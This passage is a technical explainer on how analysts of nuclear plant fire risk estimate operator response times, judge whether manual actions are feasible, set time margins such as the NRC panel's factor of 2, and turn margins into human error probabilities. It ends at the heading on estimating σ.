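After the reactor trip, the slowest crew took almost twice as long as the fastest to stop the pumps. The draft's summary gives a range of 7.6 to 11.5 minutes "from Reactor trip", but those times run from the start of the simulation, 3 minutes before the trip. Including the extra 3 minutes makes the slowest crew appear to have taken only one and a half times as long.

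Three of the crews noticed the loss at the same time, then took between half a minute and two and a half minutes to stop the pumps. The researchers would have missed this difference if they had timed only the diagnosis.

The last row matters most for anyone who uses such data, because no crew started the positive displacement pump and so there is no time to record. An average completion time includes only the crews that completed the action, so it can look reassuring even when many crews never do. Analysts therefore need to know how many crews tried as well as how long the successful ones took. Leaving out the unsuccessful crews also limits what analysts can learn by fitting a statistical distribution to the times.

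Distractions can have an even larger effect than differences between crews. Xing and colleagues cite an experiment in which 169 people, mostly male college students, compared numbers on a screen for a security task. They averaged 35 seconds without distractions and about 90 seconds with a red visual distraction nearby. In another experiment, people lost their place in a procedure on 2% of occasions without an interruption and on 14% after one lasting 22 seconds. Finding the right step again takes time. Neither experiment tested reactor operators, so the figures cannot be applied directly to a control room. But they suggest that times measured in a quiet demonstration may be poor estimates of the time needed when dozens of alarms are sounding.

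### Newer data on response times

Records from real plants seldom show how long the same action takes under different conditions, so Xing and colleagues also draw on laboratory experiments. Their two tables on timing contain only a small part of the data they had collected. The NRC released the finished collection, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System*, in January 2025. While the collection was still a draft, an NRC overview listed IDHEAS-TIME, a separate tool for estimating how widely the time required can vary, as in progress.

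Other researchers time the small steps that make up a task, so that a computer can use these times to simulate a whole response. *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis* compares times from students and professional operators and identifies statistical patterns for nine types of step. A related study, *An Investigation of Time Distributions for Task Primitives*, finds more such patterns in abnormal and emergency procedures than in standard ones.

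Step times could help analysts estimate how long an action takes when no crew has demonstrated it. However, adding them up assumes that the crew takes the right steps and moves straight from one to the next. For example, in the simulated loss of cooling water, an analyst could get a sensible estimate from step times of how long it takes to start the positive displacement pump, but none of the four crews started it.

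Xing and colleagues point out that many older methods of human reliability analysis lack the data to cover digital instruments and controls. The layout of displays and controls affects how long operators take, so a plant that replaces its panels with screens has to time its crews again on the new equipment.

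## Deciding whether an action is feasible

Comparing the estimated time available with the estimated time required is only one part of the feasibility check, because extra time doesn't help an operator who has no key to the valve room. EPRI and NRC list seven factors to check.

### The seven factors

| Factor | What rules the action out | How it can add time instead |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The time required is not shorter than the time available | |
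| Staff | The task needs more trained people than are free | Someone has to come from a distant part of the plant |
| Cues | The fire has disabled every indication that would prompt the action | The crew has to work out which readings to believe |
| Procedures and training | Neither covers the action, and the analyst cannot justify the gap | The crew has to work through unfamiliar steps |
| Access | The equipment is in the burning room, or the fire blocks every route to it | The operator takes a detour or fetches a key |
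| Tools | A necessary key, ladder or breathing set is missing | The operator has to collect it or put it on |
| Working equipment | The fire has damaged the pump or valve, so it would not respond | Someone has to operate by hand what the control room normally operates |

Any one of these factors can be enough to show that an action is not feasible. For example, if operators would have to disconnect two breakers in the room that is on fire, the analyst does not need to assess the other factors. More often, the analyst has to consider the factors together to determine that an action is not feasible.

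In the invented case of the leaking tank, suppose the alarm sounds at minute 30, which leaves the operators 30 minutes for an action that takes 20. The fire forces the operator to take a detour, which adds 4 minutes, and to put on breathing apparatus, which adds 3. The crew spends another 4 minutes sorting out false readings. None of these problems alone rules out the action, because there is still a route, a breathing set and a valid alarm. But together they raise the time required to 31 minutes, which is more than the 30 available, so the action is no longer feasible.

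Analysts can easily misjudge staffing by counting the same person twice. At one plant that EPRI and NRC describe, three of the five operators who work outside the control room belong to the fire brigade. An operator fighting the fire cannot also close a valve, so someone else on the shift has to do that. Directing several teams at once can also take more attention than the control-room crew has.

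Access can depend on when the operator needs to pass. Analysts should not credit an action that requires walking through a burning area, but they may credit one that uses the same route after the fire is out if the damage doesn't block it. Sometimes an operator can get the same result from another room, for example by pulling fuses instead of turning a valve. The analyst then has to check that alternative separately.

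An operator may reach the equipment in time but find that it no longer works. A fire can cause an electrical fault that makes a motor drive a valve past its closed position and jam it, so that nobody can open it by hand. An analyst who checked only the route and the walking time would credit an action that cannot succeed.

The guidance leaves room for judgment. A missing procedure does not always rule out an action, because trained staff can open an ordinary valve without written instructions, but the analyst must support the exception with evidence such as a walk-through. Analysts can also sometimes credit tasks that require a lot of talking while wearing breathing apparatus. The joint fire PRA method of 2005 advised little or no credit for these tasks, but by 2012 some newer sets had communication devices, and EPRI and NRC allowed credit where a careful analysis supports it. They still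 advise crediting long or strenuous work in breathing apparatus only very rarely.

### What follows from a "no"

Setting the HEP to 1.0 gives the same calculated risk as leaving the action out of the PRA, but keeping the event in the model makes it easier to enter a lower value later.

Analysts often need to reassess feasibility because they first check it when they know little about the fire. The time available may be only an engineer's estimate. The first calculations also assume that a fire destroys everything in its room. An action is then infeasible if it depends on unprotected instruments in that room or if someone would have to carry it out there. A detailed fire model may later show that the fire damages only one cabinet, which could make the action feasible.

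New information can also show that an action first judged feasible is not. For actions that exist only in a plant's fire procedures, the first check relies mainly on the plant's Appendix R compliance evaluations. Those procedures have not gone through the same validation as the emergency procedures, and a later walk-through may show that the operator's route crosses the fire area. EPRI and NRC therefore tell analysts to repeat the check throughout the analysis, including while estimating probabilities.

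### Early values for fires

A fire PRA contains many human failure events, and analysts cannot study them all in detail at the start. They can give each feasible action a rough, deliberately high HEP, called a screening value, and run the model to see which events matter. The value depends on how much the action during a fire differs from the same action in the plant's internal-events PRA, which covers accidents started by equipment failures and similar events rather than fires.

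| Kind of action | Needed within about the first hour | Needed later |
|---|---|---|
| In the internal-events PRA, with only minor fire effects | 10 times the internal-events HEP | The internal-events HEP |
| As above, but the fire causes false readings or unwanted equipment operation in one safety train | 0.1 or 10 times the internal-events HEP, whichever is greater | 0.1 or 10 times the internal-events HEP, whichever is smaller |
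| New for fires, or greatly changed by them | 1.0 | 0.1 or 10 times the internal-events HEP, whichever is smaller |
| Shutdown from outside the control room | 1.0, or 0.1 after a qualitative analysis | The same |

For example, suppose an action has an HEP of 0.002 in the internal-events PRA. If the crew needs it within the first hour, its screening value is 0.02 when the fire has only minor effects, 0.1 when the fire disturbs one safety train, and 1.0 when the fire greatly changes the action. If the crew needs it later, the corresponding values are 0.002, 0.02 and 0.02.

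The limit is one hour because by then most plants can have extra staff on site and the fire is usually out. To use the lower values, the analyst must also show that the fire's effects have settled and will not seriously hinder the operators. For example, an action needed at 90 minutes does not qualify if the fire is still damaging cables.

A screening value of 1.0 for a new fire action means that analysts give the action no credit until they have studied it further. An action that failed the feasibility check looks the same in the model, so the analyst has to record the reason for the value. Otherwise a later reader could assume that an unstudied action is impossible.

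EPRI and NRC acknowledge that the screening values have no "direct empirical basis". They come mainly from what analysts had traditionally used and from experience with earlier risk studies. The factor of 10, for instance, is meant to cover extra workload, distractions and dealings with the fire brigade, but nobody derived it by measuring how often crews fail during fires.

The rule in the third row of the table is also hard to justify. That row covers actions for which an internal-events HEP either does not exist or is not a suitable basis, yet the rule lets the analyst use ten times that HEP whenever the result is below 0.1. In the example, this gives 0.02 instead of 0.1, so the analyst reduces the assumed failure probability by a factor of five using an HEP that the guidance considers unsuitable. An entirely new action has no earlier HEP, so its value is 0.1.

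A screening value is supposed to err on the high side, because a value that is too low may make an important event look minor, so that it never receives a detailed study. The drawback of a value that is too high is that analysts spend time studying an unimportant event.

### When a few minutes change the answer

EPRI and NRC use the term "tipping points" for points where adding a few minutes to a time estimate greatly changes the HEP. The boundary of feasibility is the most abrupt of these. If 20 minutes are available and the analyst estimates that the action takes 19, the analyst goes on to assess its reliability, but if the estimate is 21, the analyst sets the HEP to 1.0. Estimates based on interviews are rarely accurate enough to distinguish between the two.

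Other tipping points come from how a method assigns probabilities. Some methods sort actions into bands by time margin, so a slightly longer time estimate can push an action into a band with a much higher HEP. The one-hour limit for screening values has a similar effect. A new action needed at 50 minutes gets a screening value of 1.0, while one needed at 70 minutes may get 0.1, even if the fire was already out in both cases.

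When an estimate lies near a tipping point, the advice is to start with the more pessimistic time, accept the higher HEP that results, and refine the estimate only if the event significantly affects the calculated risk. In the first invented example, where an operator must start a second pump, an HEP of 1.0 gave a core damage frequency of once in 10,000 years, which is high enough to justify timing more crews. If the accident began with an event a thousand times rarer, the same HEP would give a frequency of once in 10 million years, and the analyst could reasonably leave the HEP at 1.0.

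Starting with a pessimistic time estimate exposes the events whose timing matters. Starting with an optimistic one would also save effort, but it could hide mistakes. The HEP would be low and the event would look unimportant, so analysts would have no reason to recheck the estimate.

Analysts can also run the model with several different times, or treat a fast case and a slow case as separate events. Another method, ATHEANA, relies on expert judgment and has no fixed bands. Its users can show the uncertainty as a spread of possible HEPs, or split the event in two if experts would give very different probabilities for different timings.

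### Leaving the control room

A fire may force the operators out of the main control room or leave them unable to control the plant from it. They then have to go to a remote shutdown panel, which often has fewer controls and readings, and send people to operate other equipment by hand. In a 2020 supplement to NUREG-1921, EPRI and NRC divide the response into three phases:

- Phase I lasts from the start of the fire until the operators receive the cue that they may have to leave.
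- Phase II is the decision to leave.
- Phase III covers the last steps in the control room, the walk to the panel and all the work needed to bring the plant to a safe, stable state.

If heat or smoke makes the room uninhabitable, Phase II is short. Analysts assume that the crew leaves once the smoke layer reaches about 200°F (95°C), which is hot enough to cause pain, or once the smoke is too thick to see an unlit object more than 0.4 meters (16 inches) away. They set no limit for toxic gas because they assume that operators can wear breathing apparatus. Since the conditions force the crew out, analysts do not model a failure to decide to leave.

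The decision to leave is much less certain if the room is habitable but the fire has destroyed the cables that connect it to the plant. According to the 2020 supplement, most US plants had no explicit criteria for when control was lost and left the decision to senior staff. Training did not help much, because exercises usually began after the decision had been made.

Operators also regard leaving the control room as a last resort, and they expect enough controls to survive a fire. EPRI and NRC warn interviewers that they may hear, "I will never leave the control room on loss of control." The reluctance is understandable, since crews know the control room far better than the remote panel. Some procedures also tell them to shut down working pumps before they leave, so a crew that leaves too early loses pumps it could still have used.

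To get past general answers from operators, analysts first run the PRA with no credit for leaving the control room and identify the fires in which core damage is almost certain if the crew stays. They then take operators through those fires step by step and ask what they would see and do. If the operators at a plant do not agree on what counts as losing control, the analysts cannot credit them with leaving in response to a loss of control.

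#### How much time is left to decide

Analysts find the latest time for the decision by subtracting the time needed for Phase III from the time by which the plant must have cooling again. The supplement gives an example for each of the two main types of US reactor. Both examples begin with a fire in the room where the control cables converge.

| Minutes | Pressurized-water reactor | Boiling-water reactor |
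|---|---|---|
| System time window | 60 | 20 |
| Set up the remote panel | 15 | 10 |
| Restore other equipment | 15 (feedwater) | 3 (electrical power) |
| Start pumping water into the reactor | 20 | 4 |
| Total for Phase III | 50 | 17 |
| **Latest time for the decision** | **10** | **3** |

The 10 minutes and the 3 minutes both run from the start of the fire, so they have to cover both the wait for a cue and the decision. In another example in the supplement, the cues take about 10 minutes to appear and the supervisor then needs 1.5 minutes to decide. That crew has until minute 25, so its decision at about 11.5 minutes is early enough. If the pressurized-water reactor crew in the table had to wait as long for its cues, it would have no time left to decide.

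Reluctance can use up a longer window too. In one of the supplement's cases, operators have 60 minutes to restore feedwater, which takes 25 minutes once they decide to leave, so they have to decide by minute 35. But they say they would not consider control lost until they had tried bleed and feed and seen it fail, at about minute 45. Feedwater would then return at about minute 70, ten minutes too late, even if they did everything after the decision correctly.

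In some fires, operators could not act in time even if they decided instantly. At one plant, a fire could open 11 relief valves at the moment the reactor shut down, leaving 13 minutes before core damage. Closing just one of the valves from outside the control room would take about 15 minutes, so the analysts judged the whole scenario infeasible.

#### Several people in several places

After leaving, crew members work in different places, and some cannot begin until others have finished. The supplement includes a timeline for a crew that decides to leave at minute 15 and walks out at minute 17. The table gives times in minutes from the start of the fire, except for the time required.

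| Action | Can begin | Time required | Finished | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore readings at the remote panel | 20 | 2 | 22 | 38 |
| Restore feedwater | 17 | 11 | 28 | 50 |
| Close the main steam valves | 29 | 5 | 34 | 69 |
| Start a charging pump | 28 | 9 | 37 | 90 |

The operator who starts the charging pump is busy restoring feedwater until minute 28 and cannot start the pump before then. The pump's flow gauge is at the remote panel, so the operator also has to radio a colleague there for the reading. If the two cannot communicate, the action fails no matter how much time remains.

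All four actions fit within their time windows, and the charging pump has 53 minutes to spare. But if the crew took another 16 minutes to decide to leave, and the later steps took as long as before, the readings would return only at minute 38, right at their deadline. An analyst who looked only at the charging pump would miss this problem, because that job takes 9 minutes and has a 90-minute window.

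EPRI and NRC therefore ask analysts to check the whole scenario as well as each action in it. They add two factors to the original seven: the plant must have decided in advance who will be in command outside the control room, and people in different places must be able to communicate. Analysts should also recheck staffing, because a fire modeled in the PRA may require more actions than the plant assumed when it planned its shifts.

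Times from training can understate how long an action takes. A job performance measure may start when the operator is already out in the plant, and a simulated phone call may stand in for coordination with colleagues. Adding up such times leaves out some of the walking and waiting.

#### Dividing up the minutes

In a second supplement, published in 2023, EPRI and NRC recommend first giving the initial Phase III actions exactly the time they require and leaving the remaining time for the decision, because the time a crew needs to decide that it has lost control is hard to estimate. Nothing forces the crew out, so it may delay until too little time remains for the work outside.

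The method allots as much time as possible to the decision, which initially leaves no spare time for the work that follows. To allow for a slow operator or for correcting a mistake, analysts have to reduce the time allotted to the decision.

The guidance is inconsistent about whether an action with no spare time is feasible. NUREG-1921 requires the time available to exceed the time required. The 2020 supplement accepts a difference of zero as technically feasible, but notes that such a case may need more treatment when analysts estimate its probability. With no spare time, the crew succeeds only if none of the time estimates is too short.

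Earlier fire studies often avoided this work by using a single failure probability, in many cases 0.1, for the entire shutdown from outside the control room. EPRI and NRC still allow this in some applications, but only after a feasibility check. In the boiling-water reactor example, the crew has to decide within 3 minutes of the start of the fire. If the crew needed 4 minutes, it could not succeed and the correct HEP would be 1.0, but using 0.1 would credit it with a 90% chance of success.

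## How much spare time is enough

An action with one minute to spare passes the time test, but almost any delay would make the operator late. Analysts express the spare time as a time margin, which EPRI and NRC calculate as a percentage of the time required:

Time margin = (Tavail − Treqd) / Treqd × 100%

Written out with the parts of the timeline, this becomes:

Time margin = [(Tsw − Tdelay) − (Tcog + Texe)] / (Tcog + Texe) × 100%

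In the hypothetical case of the leaking tank, operators have 50 minutes and need 20, so the time margin is (50 − 20) / 20, or 150%.

EPRI and NRC describe the margin inconsistently, as the "ratio" of the time available to the time required in one place and the "difference" between them in another. The formula gives the difference as a percentage of the time required. For the tank, the difference is 30 minutes, the ratio is 2.5 and the margin is 150%. An analyst who took "ratio" literally would report a margin of 100% for an action with no spare time. Engineers also speak of "a factor of 2", which means the time available is twice the time required, a margin of 100%.

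### The 2004 expert panel

While drafting its rule on manual actions, the NRC looked for a time margin large enough to make success very likely. Records of how much longer actions take in real fires than in demonstrations would have been the best basis, but a search found no usable data. The staff also considered an existing standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, which sets minimum times for operator actions, but found it too broad and its technical basis unclear. The NRC therefore asked six experts for their judgment at two meetings in Rockville, Maryland, in April and May 2004.

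Five of the six worked for the NRC: two people with long experience as inspectors, a risk engineer who had been a senior reactor operator, an adviser on risk assessment and an engineering psychologist. The sixth was a consultant on fire and flood risk.

The experts had to judge how much time to add to a demonstrated time to allow for what the demonstration had missed, for differences between people and, at first, for differences between fires. The aim was a "high confidence of a low probability of failure". The NRC gives 95% confidence in a failure probability of 0.01 as an example, but the experts thought such numerical goals impractical.

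For each case, the facilitators described the action and each expert privately estimated the extra time. The experts then compared their figures and explained their reasons, which could reveal a delay that some had overlooked or wrongly counted. Each expert then privately made a second estimate.

#### Pulling fuses

The first case was the preventive action described earlier, in which an operator pulls fuses to keep a reactor's relief valves shut. The demonstrated time is 9 minutes, including 4 minutes for the work on the fuses, and 20 minutes are available. The table gives the total time each expert would have allowed.

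| Expert | First estimate (minutes) | After discussion (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 19 |
| 2 | 15 | 19 |
| 3 | 20 | 21 |
| 4 | 15.5 | 18 |
| 5 | 39 | 27 |
| 6 | 10 | 19 |

The first estimates implied factors of 1.1 to 4.3. After the discussion, the factors ran from 2 to 3, and five of the six were close to 2. Expert 6 had first added 1 minute and expert 1 had added 23, but both ended up adding 10.

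The discussion narrowed the range of estimates much more than it changed the median. The median was 17.75 minutes before the discussion, already about twice the demonstrated time, and 19 minutes after it. The panel could have reached a factor of about 2 from the private estimates alone, but those estimates would also have shown how much the experts disagreed.

Doubling the 9 minutes gives 18, which fits within the 20 available, so the NRC treats the action as reliable in this example. Two of the experts would still have disagreed after the discussion, because they allowed 21 and 27 minutes. An operator who faced the delays they had in mind would be too late.

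#### Waiting for the valves to open

In the second case, the crew acts only after the fire has opened the relief valves. The demonstrated time is 4.5 minutes, counted from that moment. The experts reached this case at the end of the second day, so they had to hurry and could not revise their estimates.

The NRC lists six factors, five of which range from 2.7 to 6.6. The sixth, 2.1, is not comparable with the others because the expert behind it added 13 minutes to the whole response, including finding the fire. The NRC therefore compared that estimate with 11.5 minutes instead of 4.5. It took these factors as a sign that reactive actions might need a larger margin than preventive ones.

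Part of the difference arises because some delays do not depend on the length of the job. A jammed door can add three minutes to a 5-minute job or a 50-minute one. Doubling the time for a 4.5-minute action adds only 4.5 minutes, but every expert wanted at least 7.5. The NRC had also considered requiring a fixed number of extra minutes, which would protect short actions better. The panel eventually preferred a multiplier because it gives longer tasks more extra time, so complex tasks would not need a separate margin.

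#### The May meeting

In May the same experts considered a fire that threatens one of the two trains that supply cooling water to plant equipment. The control room switches to the other train while two operators work in different parts of the plant. One pulls breakers so that the valves of the working train stay in position, and the other closes a hand-operated valve between the trains. The response has eight steps and takes 24 minutes.

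The experts' totals ranged from 28 to 46 minutes, or factors of about 1.2 to 1.9. They disagreed most about the hand-operated valve. Closing it took 4 minutes in the assumed demonstration, but one expert allowed 14. In a real fire, sprinkler water might have reached the room, and the demonstration could not include that.

In the last case, the fire has already closed three valves of the working train, and an operator has to reopen them. The base time is 32 minutes. This time the experts openly discussed how many extra minutes each step might take, and the facilitators recorded the range. The extra time for all the steps totaled between 11.2 and 27.5 minutes. The NRC describes this as an increase of roughly 50% to 100%, but it is 35% to 86% of the base time.

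None of the May estimates reached a factor of 2. The panel still settled on "at least 2", partly because some of the April estimates had been higher. It also wanted to give operators time to notice and correct their own mistakes, which demonstrations seldom include. The same factor was to cover preventive and reactive actions, both simple and complex.

The panel attached conditions to this figure. The plant had to calculate the time available for the worst reasonable fire, so that the margin did not have to cover differences between fires. The demonstration had to reproduce difficult but credible conditions, with operators starting from far away and wearing breathing apparatus if they would probably need it. A plant that doubles an estimate from a talk-through has not met these conditions.

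### How well founded the factor of 2 is

The factor is based entirely on judgment. The demonstrations were invented, although the panel agreed that 4 minutes was a reasonable time for the fuse job at many plants. Nobody compared a doubled time with the time a crew took in an actual fire. The facilitators decided that the results were too limited for a strict statistical analysis.

The NRC also notes that in any expert panel, seeking consensus can remove minority views and a dominant member can have too much influence. Its account does not show whether anyone dominated this panel, but a minority view did drop out. Expert 5, who gave the highest estimate in both April cases, still allowed three times the demonstrated time for the fuses after hearing everyone else.

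In 2003 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, advised plants not to dismiss a fire scenario as unimportant if operators have less than an hour to act and would need more than half of that time. This implies the same factor of 2, so it offers some outside support. However, the rule applies to estimated times and is meant for deciding what to study further, so it is weak evidence of how late a crew may run after a good demonstration.

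By the time the NRC published the panel's work in 2007, it had withdrawn the rule that called for the factor of 2. It kept the account as an appendix to illustrate how to think about uncertainty, and stated that a plant need not always show that factor. A plant may instead use a deliberately long estimate of the time required and explain why it covers the uncertainties, or add minutes for each uncertainty separately.

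### Industry's objections

The NRC had invited comments on a draft of the 2007 report, and most comments about the time margin came from industry. The NRC's written replies show why the final version contains no fixed number for the margin.

The Tennessee Valley Authority, the utility that owns Browns Ferry, objected that the margin reflected only one layer of fire protection, the ability to shut the reactor down. Plants also try to prevent, detect and extinguish fires, and some do this much better than others. The utility argued that strength in one layer can make up for weakness in another, and asked for a way to adjust the margin for this. The NRC answered that manual actions are typically less reliable than fire barriers, so plants have to show that the actions are reliable. This answer explains why some margin is necessary, but it doesn't explain why a plant with excellent sprinklers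 should need as much margin as a plant without them.

The owners of boiling-water reactors complained that the NRC was compounding pessimistic assumptions, because their shutdown analyses already assumed severe fires and the new criteria added every possible delay. The NRC replied that the uncertainties were real and not products of the analysis. But in its answer to the Tennessee Valley Authority, it accepted much of the point, saying that a plant may need little or no extra time if it has calculated the time available very pessimistically and its demonstration closely resembles a real fire.

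Commenters also said that the NRC was asking more of manual actions in fires than of operator actions in other accidents. The NRC answered that manual actions in fires replace a barrier. Without the barrier, one fire could damage both trains, and the plant would then depend on the action succeeding. This is a good reason for a stricter standard, but it does not establish how much stricter the standard should be.

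The NRC says it made the guidance flexible because industry had objected to a single margin. A plant can add less margin if its calculations and demonstrations cover more of the uncertainty, but the analyst has to justify the reduction. Without a fixed requirement, a plant with a margin of 80% does not automatically fail, but its analysts cannot know in advance whether a reviewer will accept their argument.

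### One plant's alternative

Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation used the flexible approach after a 2005 NRC inspection found that the plant was relying on manual actions where the rules required physical protection. The plant initially disputed the finding but later accepted it. It then looked for manual actions it could eliminate. A closer study of the electrical circuits found none, but simulations of the plant's response showed that some were unnecessary. The plant removed the need for others by rerouting cables, moving instruments and adding fire barriers.

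The plant then reviewed the remaining actions against the 2007 criteria. These actions either would have been too expensive to eliminate or had enough spare time for the plant to expect approval. The size of the margin therefore helped the plant decide where to spend money on protection. But the plant still needed the NRC's prior approval, regardless of the margin, where a fire threatened equipment that the shutdown depended on.

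Wolf Creek defines the time margin as the minutes left after the action, once the analyst has allowed for uncertainty. In the corridor fire described earlier, the margin is 136 minutes. The EPRI and NRC formula expresses the margin as a percentage of the time required. With 196 minutes available after detection and 60 required, the margin is 227%.

The two figures are also hard to compare because, under the plant's definitions, 26 of the 60 minutes are already allowances for uncertainty, such as the walks back to the control room when the radios fail. Diagnosing the problem and operating the valves takes the other 34 minutes. Doubling that would give 68 minutes, 8 more than the plant's itemized total.

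With 196 minutes available, there is enough time by either method. If only 65 minutes were available after detection, the itemized total would fit but the doubled time would not. A reviewer can check each entry in the itemized list and ask why it is not larger. But the list covers only the delays that somebody thought of, while a multiplier also leaves room for others.

### From a margin to a probability

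A PRA needs an HEP for each action, so judging an action "reliable" is not enough. For fires, EPRI and NRC offer a method called scoping, which takes less work than a detailed analysis and usually gives lower HEPs than the screening values. The analyst answers the questions in a flowchart, then looks up the HEP in a table by time margin.

The method applies only to actions that have passed the feasibility check and are fairly easy to diagnose. Operators must have procedures, training and the necessary equipment. If the readings they would see do not match the procedure, the HEP is 1.0 unless the analyst does a detailed study.

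Separate flowcharts cover actions in the control room, actions elsewhere in the plant, actions after command has moved out of the control room, and the correction of errors caused by false readings. Their tables start from a human error probability (HEP) of 0.001, which applies to a simple control-room action with the fire already out, more than 30 minutes available and a time margin of at least 100%. The HEPs for worse conditions are multiples of this value.

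| Condition | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| The fire is still burning when the cue comes | 10 |
| 30 minutes or less are available | 5 |
| The work is complex, for example because several people must coordinate | 5 |
| There is smoke, but nobody needs breathing apparatus | 2 |
| There is smoke and operators need breathing apparatus | 4 |
| The margin is 50–99% | 5 |
| The action takes place outside the control room | 2 |

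The human error probability (HEP) is 1.0 if the time margin is below 50% or the smoke is too thick to work in. Some combinations of bad conditions also raise the HEP to 1.0 or require a margin of at least 100%.

#### The leaking tank

In the leaking tank case, an operator closes a valve out in the plant, so the starting HEP of 0.001 doubles to 0.002. Unless the analyst knows the type of fire, the method assumes that it burns for 70 minutes. The alarm sounds at minute 10, within that period, so the HEP rises tenfold to 0.02. For a few types, such as turbine-generator fires, the analyst always assumes that the fire is still burning. The crew has 50 minutes, one person turns one valve, and there is no smoke on the route. The margin is 150%, so no further multiplier applies and the final HEP is 0.02.

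Even this simple case requires some judgment. The guidance generally treats work in several locations as complex. An analyst who counted the place where the operator fetches the key as a second location would get 0.1.

If the alarm comes later and everything else stays the same, the HEP changes in jumps.

| Alarm at minute | Time available (minutes) | Time margin | HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 150% | 0.02 |
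| 20 | 40 | 100% | 0.02 |
| 21 | 39 | 95% | 0.1 |
| 29 | 31 | 55% | 0.1 |
| 30 | 30 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 31 | 29 | 45% | 1.0 |

Delaying the alarm from minute 10 to minute 20 cuts the operator's spare time by ten minutes but does not change the HEP. Delaying it to minute 31 raises the HEP fiftyfold, to 1.0. The operator would still finish nine minutes early, so the action is feasible, but the scoping method gives it no credit. An HEP of 1.0 here means only that the action needs a closer look. EPRI and NRC advise a detailed analysis when the margin is close to 50% and the choice of HEP affects the results.

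The guidance leaves open whether the minutes a crew spends sorting out false alarms count as delay or as part of the time required, and the jumps make that choice matter more. Suppose the alarm sounds at minute 10 and the sorting takes 6 minutes. The same response has a margin of 120% and an HEP of 0.02 if the analyst counts those minutes as delay, but a margin of 92% and an HEP of 0.1 if the analyst adds them to the time required.

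#### Longer actions

EPRI and NRC took the 100% threshold from the 2004 panel but apply it more widely. The panel considered only actions outside the control room and thought essentially all of them would occur within the first hour of a fire. The scoping method also covers control-room actions and actions needed many hours later.

An engineer at one of the two plants that tested the method doubted that a 100% margin was appropriate for longer-term actions. The doubt is reasonable, since a three-hour action would require three spare hours, and few of the delays the panel discussed last that long. The published tables give some credit for margins of 50% to 99%, but they use the same percentages for long and short actions.

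Many late actions have so much time that the threshold makes no difference. At the other test plant, one scenario began with a fire that opened a relief valve, and the reactor lost coolant. Operators would have to open another valve by hand before the tank supplying the emergency pumps ran out. The cue comes at 180 minutes, leaving 120 minutes, and the work at the valve takes 25. Even if diagnosis took another 25 minutes, the margin would be 140%. Because the fire would be out by then, with no smoke, and the work is simple, the HEP from the tables is 0.002, a tenth of the value for the leaking tank.

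#### Where the values come from

Like the screening values, the scoping HEPs have no direct empirical basis, as EPRI and NRC acknowledge. They chose the starting value of 0.001 by expert judgment, then found that it was broadly in line with the values older methods give for similar conditions, and often higher. But those methods do not cover fires, so the comparison used a case in which the fire was already out and could not test the tenfold increase for a fire that is still burning. EPRI and NRC also offer no data for the fivefold increase below a margin of 100%, or for withdrawing all credit below 50%.

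## The probability of finishing too late

The scoping tables use expert judgment to convert a time margin into a probability. Analysts can instead estimate how widely crews' times vary and calculate how often operators would finish too late. Comparing typical times does not give this frequency. If the median time required is 20 minutes and exactly 20 minutes are available, half the crews finish too late. With 21 minutes available, the action passes the time test based on typical times, but almost half the crews may still be late.

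### Modeling how crews' times vary

Most crews finish fairly close to the median time, but a few take much longer. A normal distribution (a symmetrical bell curve) fits this pattern badly, so analysts often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times are normally distributed. The lognormal distribution has two parameters, the median and σ (sigma), the standard deviation of those logarithms. A larger σ means that crews' times differ more. One crew in 20 takes more than 1.9 times the median when σ is 0.4, and more than 3.2 times the median when σ is 0.7.

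A crew is late if its time exceeds the time available, which is the same as the logarithm of its time exceeding ln(Tavail). On the bell curve, that limit lies ln(Tavail / median) / σ standard deviations above the center. The probability of being late is the share of the curve beyond the limit:

P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(Tavail / median) / σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its center.

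The fuse-pulling job took 9 minutes in the assumed demonstration, with 20 minutes available. If 9 minutes is the median and σ is 0.4, the limit is ln(20/9) / 0.4 = 2.0 standard deviations above the median on the log scale, and about 2% of crews are late. With the same median and a σ of 0.7, about 13% are late. If the median is 18 minutes and σ is 0.4, the typical crew has two minutes to spare, but about 40% of crews are late.

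The same formula gives the probability for any ratio of the time available to the median time required.

| Time available ÷ median time required | σ = 0.28 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.00004 | 0.003 | 0.06 |

The row for a ratio of 2 applies to the 2004 panel's factor of 2. To reach the NRC's example failure probability of 0.01, the limit has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the center, so σ can be at most ln(2) / 2.33, or about 0.30. If crews differ more than that, a limit of twice the median gives a failure probability above 0.01.

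However, the panel doubled a demonstrated time, which usually comes from a single crew. Suppose the plant picks the demonstration crew at random and a different crew faces the accident. The two crews' times vary independently, so the standard deviation of the difference between their logarithms is σ√2. With σ at 0.30, the second crew has a 5% chance of needing more than twice the first crew's time, compared with a 1% chance of needing more than twice the median time. Timing several crews and doubling their median would remove most of this increase.

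An analyst who starts from a slow crew's time gets a much lower probability. If σ is 0.4 and the time available is twice the 95th-percentile time, which only one crew in 20 exceeds, the probability of being late is about 0.04%. A 100% margin can therefore mean a failure probability of about 4% or about 0.04%, depending on which crew's time the analyst used.

### Replacing the jumps with a curve

In the scoping method, one extra minute of delay can multiply the HEP by five. The lognormal model has no such jumps. The table shows its results for the leaking tank, with a median time required of 20 minutes and a σ of 0.4.

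| Alarm at minute | Time available (minutes) | Probability of being late | Scoping HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 21 | 39 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 31 | 29 | 0.18 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

The last two columns measure slightly different things, because the scoping HEP also covers mistakes such as closing the wrong valve. Yet with the alarm at minute 20, it is lower than the probability of lateness alone. A larger σ would widen that gap.

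The last row shows why the model cannot replace the feasibility check. With exactly 20 minutes available, the action fails the time test and its HEP is 1.0, yet the model predicts that half the crews will succeed. That prediction is reasonable only if 20 minutes is a median and crews vary as the model assumes. The model also does not account for a missing key or a blocked corridor.

### Estimating σ

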